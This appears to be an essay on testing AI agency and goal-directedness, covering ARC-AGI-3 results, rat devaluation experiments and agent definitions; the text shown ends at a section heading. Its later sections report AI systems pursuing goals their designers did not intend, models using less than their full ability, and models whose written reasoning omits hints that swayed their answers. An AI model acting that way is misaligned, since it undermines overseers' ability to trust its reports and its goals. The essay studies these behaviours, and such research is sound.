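In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. A person who wrote down one move every two seconds would need about eighteen hours for the fifteen-disk version. Almost everyone would make a mistake along the way, and very few people would take that as evidence that the person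 couldn't reason.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the language model Claude Opus with most of its writing, objected that the test didn't distinguish an inability to reason from a limit on how much a model can write, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. The river-crossing puzzle illustrates the second objection. Several pairs of people have to cross under restrictions on who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, so neither a model nor a person could solve those versions.

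Arithmetic supports the objection about length. Suppose a model gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99.9% of the time. It would have about an 88% chance of completing the seven-disk solution without a mistake, a 36% chance with ten disks, and practically no chance with fifteen. Its accuracy on the whole puzzle would collapse even though its skill at each move stayed the same.

However, limits on output don't explain all the failures, because the models of 2025 had room to write out 1,023 moves. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles in July 2025. Given only solvable river crossings, models solved versions with more than a hundred pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution a few steps at a time. So the river-crossing result came largely from a flaw in the test, while the Tower of Hanoi result was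 at least partly a real weakness in those models.

The Tower of Hanoi is a familiar task for a model because it is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. A model that has learned the method but loses its place after two hundred moves has trouble carrying out a long routine, which is a different problem from being unable to work out what to do in a new situation.

### Games without instructions

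ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes much closer to testing unfamiliar situations. It has 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They also aimed to exclude levels that a player pressing keys at random would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

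The foundation tested 486 members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received no instructions about the games and had one attempt at each, with a thirty-minute limit. They earned $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the final set only if at least two of them finished every level.

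*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100% of the games. This is true of people as a group, but a typical person may not solve all 135, since up to eight of the ten people who tried a given game may have failed. Assuming that an ordinary adult would win every game is the mistake Buckner describes, which is to overestimate human performance.

The scoring is demanding too. For each level, the foundation's baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, or the higher of the middle two values if the number of people is even. If the baseline is h actions and the machine takes a, its score for the level is (h/a)², with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A machine that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. A machine that won every game but always took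 twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25% overall. Many of the people who finished a level would also score well below 100% on it.

When the test came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.50%. An earlier version of the foundation's report gave the same model 0.25%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at that time was the second-best of the ten players. The later use of a less exceptional human baseline may explain some of the increase, though both scores are tiny.

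Scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

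The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The later scores in the last column come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't state the harness. They are presumably from runs with the providers' own features, because *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives much lower standard scores and matches two of the higher ones to such features. Many smaller models still do badly. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 2.82% in October, so even late in 2026 it would be wrong to say that machines in general can play these games.

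With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because it thought a machine might need far more exploration than a person even if it won. Anyone who cited the March scores as proof that programmed systems can't handle new situations would have had to withdraw the claim within six months.

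### What the gap between harnesses means

Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A person playing under the same rule would forget everything between turns except what was on her notepad. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the provider's adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets long. Keeping this record matters more than how much the model reasons on each turn. With OpenAI's adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness at maximum effort.

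OpenAI had already complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and OpenAI reported 38.3% when the reasoning was kept. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but the title claims only a threefold one, so the two figures may not come from exactly the same games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them, but that harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format are not. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also quotes his warning that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue".

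An earlier experiment shows why Chollet's distinction matters. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. A handcrafted strategy can raise a machine's score by adding people's insight, whereas preserving a model's reasoning doesn't tell it how to play. Preserving reasoning is like letting the lost traveller remember which corridors she has tried, while a handcrafted strategy is more like giving her a map that shows the exit.

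The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models with each other, because it gives every model the same interface. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since the people in San Francisco remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next. If the whole system is the candidate for agency, its memory is part of the candidate, as a person's memory is part of her.

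Comparing scores across the two columns is a mistake whichever harness one prefers. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first figure came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness.

Even with the adapter, the conditions aren't equal. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted. In a separate trial, Astra could write and run its own programs, including a maze solver, but the people had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

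The format of the games may also have hidden what the earlier models could do. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five new games that follow the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible but use short strings of text instead of coloured grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.40% in the foundation's own test, cleared every level of all five. The foundation had argued that perception wasn't what held models back, because they could get through some games in the original format with the right harness. Both findings may be correct, since a model that can read the grid with help may still use so much of its capacity doing so that little remains for working out the rules. Five games modelled on the easier public set aren't enough to settle this.

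It is also unclear how new the games still were by the summer. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning maintains. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what Anthropic used. The foundation made its private games deliberately different from the public ones, so practice on the public set can't fully explain the later scores. But the genre was no longer as new to the machines as it was to people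 arriving at the test centre.

### A comparison with invented numbers

A small example with invented figures illustrates the effect of a faulty interface. A group of employees and a machine each attempt 100 deliveries in a familiar warehouse and 100 in a rearranged one. The examiner divides each side's score in the rearranged warehouse by its score in the familiar one to find how much of its success it keeps.

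| Participant | Familiar layout | New layout | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Machine, original interface | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| Machine, repaired interface | 90 | 63 | 70% |

At first the machine seems to adapt worse than the people. Then an engineer discovers that the software cuts off any map longer than 200 lines. The old map fit within that limit, but the new one doesn't, so the machine never received the last few aisles. When the engineer gives the machine the whole map, it completes 63 deliveries in the new layout, keeps 70% of its earlier success and overtakes the people.

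The repair is legitimate because the people had the whole map from the start. If the engineer had added a list of the best routes, the 63 deliveries would partly have measured the engineer's knowledge of the warehouse. The conditions for the people need the same attention. Perhaps the employees' copy of the new map was in tiny print, and with a readable copy they would make 60 deliveries. They would then keep 75% and be ahead again.

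The examiner should also repeat the familiar version after the repair, in case the machine improves there too. If its score on that version rose from 90 to 99, it would keep only about 64% of it. The original difference between 48 and 45 deliveries could also be chance, since repeated runs of 100 would typically vary by more than that. The difference between 63 and 48 is more convincing, but a careful examiner would still repeat the test in another layout.

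Rankings also change in real tests. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about eleven points on the standard harness, but is slightly behind when the models use what are presumably their providers' own features.

### Winning a game and choosing freely

The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence against the second premise of the argument from failure, that no programmed machine can cope with unfamiliar situations. They also bear on McCarthy's modest account of free will. Astra's notes tracked objects and rules and set out sequences of moves in advance, which suggests that it worked out where its actions would lead. These notes are better evidence than a model's description of its own thinking usually is, because Astra relied on them to play.

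Astra's scores don't show that it compared several plans and preferred one, and most accounts of free will require more than that. The foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities its games test because players have to discover what counts as winning. But each game has a fixed way to win, and the prompt for the official tests in March gave every model the goal of winning. Working out what somebody else has defined as winning is different from having a goal of one's own. A high score doesn't even show which goal the system pursued, since it might have learned to pursue something else that coincides with winning in these games.

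The games also give a player only one kind of reason to choose a move, which is that it helps to win, so the player never has to decide whether something else matters more. A system could play perfectly and still be unable to stop for a person who needed help, or to recognise that a game wasn't worth finishing.

A few of the people in San Francisco rushed through the games with little effort and dropped the difficult ones to try more of the easier ones. The foundation thought they had misunderstood how the payments worked and excluded their sessions from the analysis. Excluding the sessions is sensible when measuring how efficiently people learn a game. But they would especially interest an examiner who wanted to know whether people play freely, because these players had apparently seen a reason to stop and acted on it.

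## How to test for goals and for control

A goal and a routine can produce the same behaviour for as long as the routine works. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing brings it, or because the sight of the lever triggers the movement. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes when the value of its outcome changes, or when the action no longer brings that outcome about. A habit persists despite these changes. Experimenters can therefore tell the two apart by making the food less desirable, or by breaking the link between pressing and food, and then observing whether the rat keeps pressing.

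### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then taught some rats to dislike the food they had worked for, and others to dislike the other food. When the rats could press the lever again, those that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

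The lever delivered no food during this test, because a rat that tasted the spoiled food could have learned to press less even if it hadn't known beforehand what pressing produced. The comparison group matters because developing an aversion might make any rat less active. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference in pressing must have come from what the rats had learned about the lever and its particular food.

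The result can change with practice. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain that rats with moderate training work less for a spoiled reward, while rats with extensive training may keep pressing for it. The same movement can therefore be goal-directed at first and a habit some weeks later. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies actions did not become habits even after extensive training. De Wit and colleagues also cite evidence that rats stay goal-directed if they learn with a choice of two responses.

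### Breaking the link between action and reward

The other test, contingency degradation, leaves the reward as attractive as before but makes the action pointless. Experimenters measure the link between an action and its outcome with

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes an experiment in which a rat's first press in any second had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. The experimenters then began to deliver pellets with the same chance in seconds when the rat did not press. This reduced ΔP, the chance of a pellet with a press minus the chance without one, from 0.05 to 0. Pressing still produced pellets as often as before, but the rat could now get just as many without pressing. An animal that presses because of what pressing achieves should then press less often.

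Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, made the action harmful. Students pressed keys for coins, which at first arrived with probability 0.6 after a press and never without one. Later the coins arrived with probability 0.6 after a press and 0.9 without one, so ΔP was −0.3 and pressing lost money. In the first experiment, the 50 students practised one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in only six. If practice had created a habit, they should have found it harder to stop the well-practised response. They cut both by about the same amount, from 0.90 to 0.38 presses a second for the well-practised one and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. Two further experiments also found no effect of extra practice.

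### Why people rarely fail these tests

De Wit and colleagues had already tried five times to create habits in people through repetition. In one experiment, students pressed a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist, either twice or 33 times for each warning signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist was safe. In another experiment, 51 people pressed keys for M&Ms and popcorn. Those who trained for one day averaged about 2,100 presses, and those who trained for three days averaged about 11,400. Everyone then ate as much as they wanted of one snack. Both groups pressed less for that snack afterward, with no reliable difference between them.

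Only one earlier study had created habits in people this way. De Wit and colleagues noticed that its participants were told on the first day that they need not keep pressing if they no longer wanted the food. People who trained for one day heard this on the day of the test, while people who trained for three days had heard it two days before. The groups might have differed because the three-day group remembered the instruction less well, though de Wit and colleagues suspect that such details are minor.

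A person can also have good reasons to keep pressing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that someone who is full of popcorn may still want some for later, or may be bored. They replaced snacks with money and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Most of their 107 participants then behaved in a goal-directed way, however long they had trained. The devaluation had more often worked badly for those who kept pressing, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. Apparent habits in two earlier data sets followed the same pattern.

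Longer or more demanding procedures have had some success in producing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a phone app produced habits, although the most engaged users tended to remain goal-directed. The task in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses within about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude 30% to 50% of participants. Other studies find habitual responses when people must answer very fast, and goal-directed ones when the same people have more time. People probably form habits in the laboratory but override them when they can. If so, someone who fails a devaluation test may have a strong habit or weak control over it, and the test alone cannot show which.

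### Running the tests on a machine

Suppose the warehouse robot has learned to take red crates to one station and blue crates to another. The examiner makes the red crates worthless by marking their contents in the stock list as recalled. She then switches off training, stops the stations from confirming deliveries, and counts how many crates of each color the robot delivers. The blue crates serve as a comparison, like the comparison food in the rat experiment. If red deliveries fall and blue deliveries don't, the value of a delivery influences what the robot does.

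The robot's internal design affects what this test can find. Adlam and colleagues borrow a classification of artificial agents from a textbook by Russell and Norvig. A robot vacuum that turns whenever it meets an obstacle is a simple reflex agent, and one that also remembers where it has cleaned is a model-based reflex agent. A robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that reaches the passenger's destination in time is a goal-based agent. The taxi's goal can change, for example if the passenger cancels. The vacuum does not represent a clean floor as valuable, so its behavior will not change when the examiner changes the value of clean floors.

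A robot that learned by trial and error is harder to judge, because its training may have stored which moves lead to reward without storing what the reward is. If its settings are frozen, it will probably go on carrying red crates. Butlin could still count it as an agent because of the way it learned, so the same robot can meet his condition and fail the devaluation test.

The examiner also has to check that the devaluation worked. If the robot never reads the stock list, it has no information about the recall, and the devaluation has failed, as it did for the participant who still wanted popcorn. She could ask the robot which stock has been recalled, or see whether it uses the stock list for some other job.

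For the contingency test, she could install a conveyor that brings red crates to the station as often as the robot does. Fetching them would then achieve nothing, just as pressing achieved nothing for the rats. The robot must be able to see the crates arriving without its help, and it must gain something by stopping, such as a fuller battery. Otherwise, continuing to fetch them would show little. Unlike the devaluation test, this one requires the robot to learn from what happens, so the examiner must leave its learning switched on or let it keep a record of recent deliveries.

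With a language-model agent, the prompt can spoil either test. If the prompt includes "ignore recalled crates", the agent may stop because it was told to, not because the crates have lost their value. An agent told to "deliver every crate on the list" may notice the recall and continue anyway to follow the instruction. The prompt should therefore be the same in every condition and give no advice about what to do if a delivery becomes pointless. Testers can put the recall notice in a document that the agent reads anyway, and in the comparison condition replace it with a recall of something irrelevant to the task. The model's training data probably includes many stories in which people take recalled goods off the shelves, so an unusual reason for the crates to be worthless would make a better test.

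### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Devaluation tests start from a guess about what the system wants, which may be wrong. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over pits and avoids monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but it pursued a goal its designers had not intended.

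The agent's skill in getting to the end suggests that it had a goal, but an examiner who counted only coins would have given it a low score and might have concluded that it had none. A system can fail at the designer's goal while succeeding at one of its own, which is another reason not to treat failure in an unfamiliar situation as evidence that the system is merely mechanical.

The agent's goal is harder to identify. It may have been heading for the end wall, or moving right whenever it could. Telling these apart would require levels with the wall on the left. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that an observer who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent sees everything and always acts optimally.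 It also cites a newer proof that inferences about goals are strictly limited when the agent's picture of the world differs from the actual world.

Rohin Shah and colleagues, also in 2022, described a similar failure in an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a guide that used a wrong order, the agent followed the guide and collected penalties. In another of Langosco's games, agents had to collect keys to open chests. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them even when they already had more than they could use.

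Arghal and colleagues saw something like this in a language model that had not been trained on their task. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to move through a small maze to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Few of its moves were mistakes, but 75% of the mistakes took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If they are right, the training text gave the model a weaker pull towards a second goal, besides the one in the prompt.

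### How much of its ability a system uses

A poor result can also come from a lack of effort. A model that builds the wrong tower of blocks may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may be able to measure them and not bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

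GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model used its full ability, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose random choices build towers 14 cm high on average. A model that could build an 18 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one scores 3/4. A weaker model that could reach only 16 cm, and does, scores 1, although its tower is lower.

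To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each part of the task separately. In one task, the model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%, but the model could measure as often as it liked. In a separate test, it only had to find the height of one block. The researchers simulated 10,000 towers it would have chosen with errors of the size it made in that test, and compared them with the towers it built. In other tasks, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while a fifth of its actions went wrong and random passages from Wikipedia interrupted it.

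Most of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not use their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but continued without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, which must have been wrong because no block was taller than 10 cm. Averaging four readings would have halved the typical error.

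The models ranked in roughly the same order on the four main tasks, and in a similar order on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. The score also differs from plain success. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was its only task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement, so its score was low.

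Everitt and colleagues also checked whether length explained the shortfall, since long records can make a language model less accurate. They led the Gemini models through the parts of the task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length alone did not explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

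However, the score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring might be pursuing one of those aims instead. People also trade accuracy for time when they check a restaurant bill only once. The experiments also used models from early 2025 without a separate reasoning stage, because reasoning models kept making up the environment's replies. The method is therefore more useful now than the ranking of models.

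### Changing a reason and changing a detail

To test whether reasons guide a system, an examiner can change one relevant fact and one irrelevant detail separately, then compare the effects. Suppose three robots can each take a short aisle or a longer route. In some runs, a person is kneeling in the short aisle. In others, the aisle is clear but somebody has painted the racks blue. The invented figures below show how many times in 100 runs each robot took the longer route.

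| Robot | Clear aisle, grey racks | Person in aisle, grey racks | Clear aisle, blue racks | Shift for the reason | Shift for the detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 85 | 12 | +75 | +2 |
| B | 10 | 85 | 70 | +75 | +60 |
| C | 10 | 14 | 11 | +4 | +1 |

Robots A and B look equally considerate if the examiner tests only how they respond to the person. The blue racks show that B avoids almost anything that looks different. Robot C is steady but hardly responds to either change. Differences of two or four runs in 100 could easily be due to chance.

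Robot A might still have a hand-written rule to go round people, so the examiner should try reasons that nobody is likely to have prepared it for, such as wet concrete or a sleeping dog. She should also vary their strength. A robot that goes round a person should not go equally far round a photograph of one, and it might reasonably go past the person if there is a fire behind it.

Arghal and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B. They rotated, reflected and transposed its mazes, and swapped the start with the goal, all of which leave a maze exactly as hard as before. The model's performance did not change measurably. The useless key was also irrelevant, but it changed the model's behaviour. A model can therefore ignore one kind of irrelevant detail and be influenced by another, particularly one that resembles a reason. People may do this too, as the disputed study of dimes in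 telephone booths suggested, so the examiner needs human results for the same pairs of changes before she lowers the machine's score.

The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a reason. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse after being told that its answer didn't matter. If an answer really doesn't matter, that is a fairly good reason to put less effort into it, but a tester who hadn't allowed for that reason might judge the model unreliable.

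### Changing an internal state

Behavioural tests don't show how a system arrives at its actions. An engineer could check whether the warehouse robot meets List's condition of control by editing its map, but a neural network has no labelled map to edit. Researchers first have to find out whether some pattern in the network's activity represents its surroundings, and then whether changing that pattern changes the action.

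They usually look for such patterns with a probe, a small separate program that learns to read information from the network's activity. In the maze experiments, a probe reconstructed the maze from the activity of GPT-OSS-20B before the model began to reason, and got about 70% of the squares right. It placed the model and the goal in roughly the right area but was vague about walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. Still, the result suggests that the model sometimes made a sensible choice with a poor map, as the lost traveller did.

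A probe can find information that the network never uses. So Arghal and colleagues also replaced parts of the network's activity with activity from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only when they did this at the text that described the maze or just before the answer. The map may be spread across many layers and guide the model that way, but these experiments do not show that the map the probe found controls what the model does.

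Other experiments have had clearer results. Arghal and colleagues mention one in which researchers trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello and found that it contained a representation of the board that affected its predictions. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found patterns that represented the routes the network would take, and they could make it follow different routes by changing those patterns. The same year, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the second line, its activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the model ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

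The couplet is good evidence because the model had to write a whole new line to suit the changed ending. Changing a goal and leaving the system to work out the rest is a better test than editing the system just before its output to make it say "left", which shows no more than pushing the robot's wheels to the left. If the examiner changes the robot's destination from the red station to the blue one, the robot should turn left from some starting points and right from others. She should also make random edits of the same size, which should cause confusion or no change, but not a sensible journey to the blue station.

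An intervention of this kind shows that a representation guides behaviour, but not that the agent endorses the goal or that its choice was undetermined. Stimulating a person's brain can also change how they move, but nobody knows how to edit a person's intention as precisely as an engineer can edit a machine's map. Holding people and machines to the same standard of evidence therefore means accepting that some tests can be done only on machines.

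### Why a system's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking a system why it acted would be much easier than testing it, but even people's answers, though reasonably reliable, can miss a cause. Maier's participants benefited from a swinging cord but seldom mentioned it. What people can say about an action may also differ from what controls it. Molinero and colleagues describe a study in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder knew as well as other people how much an action achieved, but kept doing it more often than they did when it achieved little.

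With language models, the gaming problem applies to explanations too. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of steps estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is how people learn to add at school but not what the model had done.

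A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced its answer. In another 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. On average, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

These reports are sometimes accurate. Lindsey later inserted patterns for particular concepts into the activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Reports that are right one time in five under special conditions have some connection to what is going on inside the model, but they are a poor basis for judging control.

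An examiner can test an agent's explanation by treating it as a prediction. If the agent says it took the long way because the floor was wet, she can dry the floor and run the task again. If it still takes the long way, its explanation was probably wrong, however reasonable it sounded. The same check works on people, provided they don't remember what they said the first time.

### Two formal definitions of an agent

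Researchers have also tried to define agents mathematically. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea of explaining a system by its beliefs and desires into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description. A device description says directly which output follows each input. An agent description gives a goal and derives the outputs by working out what would achieve it. Given some observed behaviour b, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

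P(agent | b) = P(b | agent)P(agent) / [P(b | agent)P(agent) + P(b | device)P(device)]

P(b | agent) is an average over the possible goals, weighted by how likely each goal was beforehand, and P(b | device) is a similar average over possible input-output rules.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a robot passes ten new junctions, each with four exits, and always takes the best exit towards the packing station. Suppose there are 20 equally likely goals, and a robot with a given goal takes the best exit with probability 0.9. Ignoring the other goals, which fit badly, the agent description gives the ten moves a probability of 1/20 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.017. A device description that makes no predictions about new junctions gives each move a probability of 1/4, or about one in a million for all ten. If both descriptions were equally likely at first, the evidence now favours the agent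 description by about 18,000 to 1.

Suppose the robot then repeats exactly the same trip. The device description records what the robot did at each junction and predicts every move with certainty, while the agent description still allows for a mistake one time in ten. After ten repetitions, the device description is about twice as likely as the agent description. A robot on a fixed route therefore looks more and more like a device, so evidence of a goal has to come from new starting points. This fits what the experiments with rats suggest about practice.

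The calculation depends on which goals and rules the examiner lists and how likely she thinks each one is beforehand. If she leaves out the robot's real goal, its behaviour may look like a device's. The description of a device with enough memory could also include a rule for every junction in every building, and the result would then depend on how much she penalises such a long list. Because the method uses only behaviour, the examiner cannot use it to distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that perfectly copies its movements.

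*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Its causal graphs include ordinary variables, such as the robot's turn and the crate's final position, and the mechanisms behind them, such as the robot's policy and the layout that determines where each turn leads. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which mechanisms respond. If the robot's policy changes when she alters where its turns lead, its turn may be a decision.

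A further step distinguishes the agent's goals from what it wants only as a means to them. Suppose the robot takes crates to a station, where a lift carries them to a van, and it changes its policy when crates begin to go missing at the station. The experimenter then disconnects the lift, so that nothing at the station affects the van. If the policy still responds to what happens at the station, getting crates there is one of the robot's goals. If it no longer responds, getting crates to the station was only a means of getting them to the van.

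This definition works well for CoinRun, because moving the coin and moving the end of the level are the interventions it requires. But an experimenter can change a game's layout far more easily than a city's streets, and the result depends on which variables she puts in the graph and what she counts as the system adapting. A robot with frozen settings may keep the same policy when the layout changes, even though it would have learned a different one if its engineers had trained it in the new layout. Kenton and colleagues allow the process that created a system to count, so that robot could still qualify as an agent.

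Adlam and colleagues cite a proof by Richens and Everitt that a system must have learned a causal model of its world if it can itself adapt to a wide enough range of changes.

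## The test applied to a thermostat, a wasp, a person and a language-model agent

Two researchers have judged whether particular AI systems act freely, one by considering what best explains the systems' behaviour and the other by questioning the systems. Both methods have problems that matter for similar assessments.

### Martela's case for Voyager

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) applies List's three conditions to Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictitious assassin drone. Minecraft is a computer game in which players dig up materials to make tools. He argues that the only viable explanation of the two machines' behaviour is that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this functional free will. He doesn't claim that either machine is conscious, or that its intentions alter physical chains of causes.

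His evidence for the first condition is that agents of this kind set themselves goals, break them into plans and adjust their tactics to what they sense. For the second, he looks for internal processes, such as deliberation and foresight, that give a system more than one real option, as ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains. For the third, the system's own states, rather than chance or outside force, must cause its actions.

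*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the system in enough detail to check these claims. Voyager uses GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to propose a task based on what Voyager is carrying, what is nearby, its hunger level and which tasks it has completed before. GPT-4 then writes a short program to do the task, checks the result and suggests corrections. Voyager stores working programs in a library for later use. After four failed rounds, the harness prompts GPT-4 for a different task.

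Voyager pursues goals in some sense. It discovered 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents the researchers compared it with. But the designers wrote its overall goal, "discovering as many diverse things as possible", into the prompt. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which describes a later version that can also use images, adds that the prompt concentrates on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. Voyager therefore chooses the steps towards a goal that people gave it. An employee may do the same, so this doesn't rule out agency, but "sets itself goals" is too generous.

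Voyager also has several possible tasks at any moment. The researchers removed deliberate randomness from everything except the choice of task, where they allowed a little for variety. Hardly any of Voyager's behaviour is therefore random, but List's condition doesn't require randomness.

The best evidence for control comes from experiments that Wang and colleagues ran for another purpose. When they replaced the proposed tasks with random ones, Voyager discovered 93% fewer items. When people broke a building job into steps for it, Voyager built a house. The task description is therefore what List, following other philosophers, calls a control variable, meaning that changing it systematically changes the behaviour. But a description written by a person works just as well, so these experiments cannot show that the intention was Voyager's own.

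### Whether a simpler explanation would do

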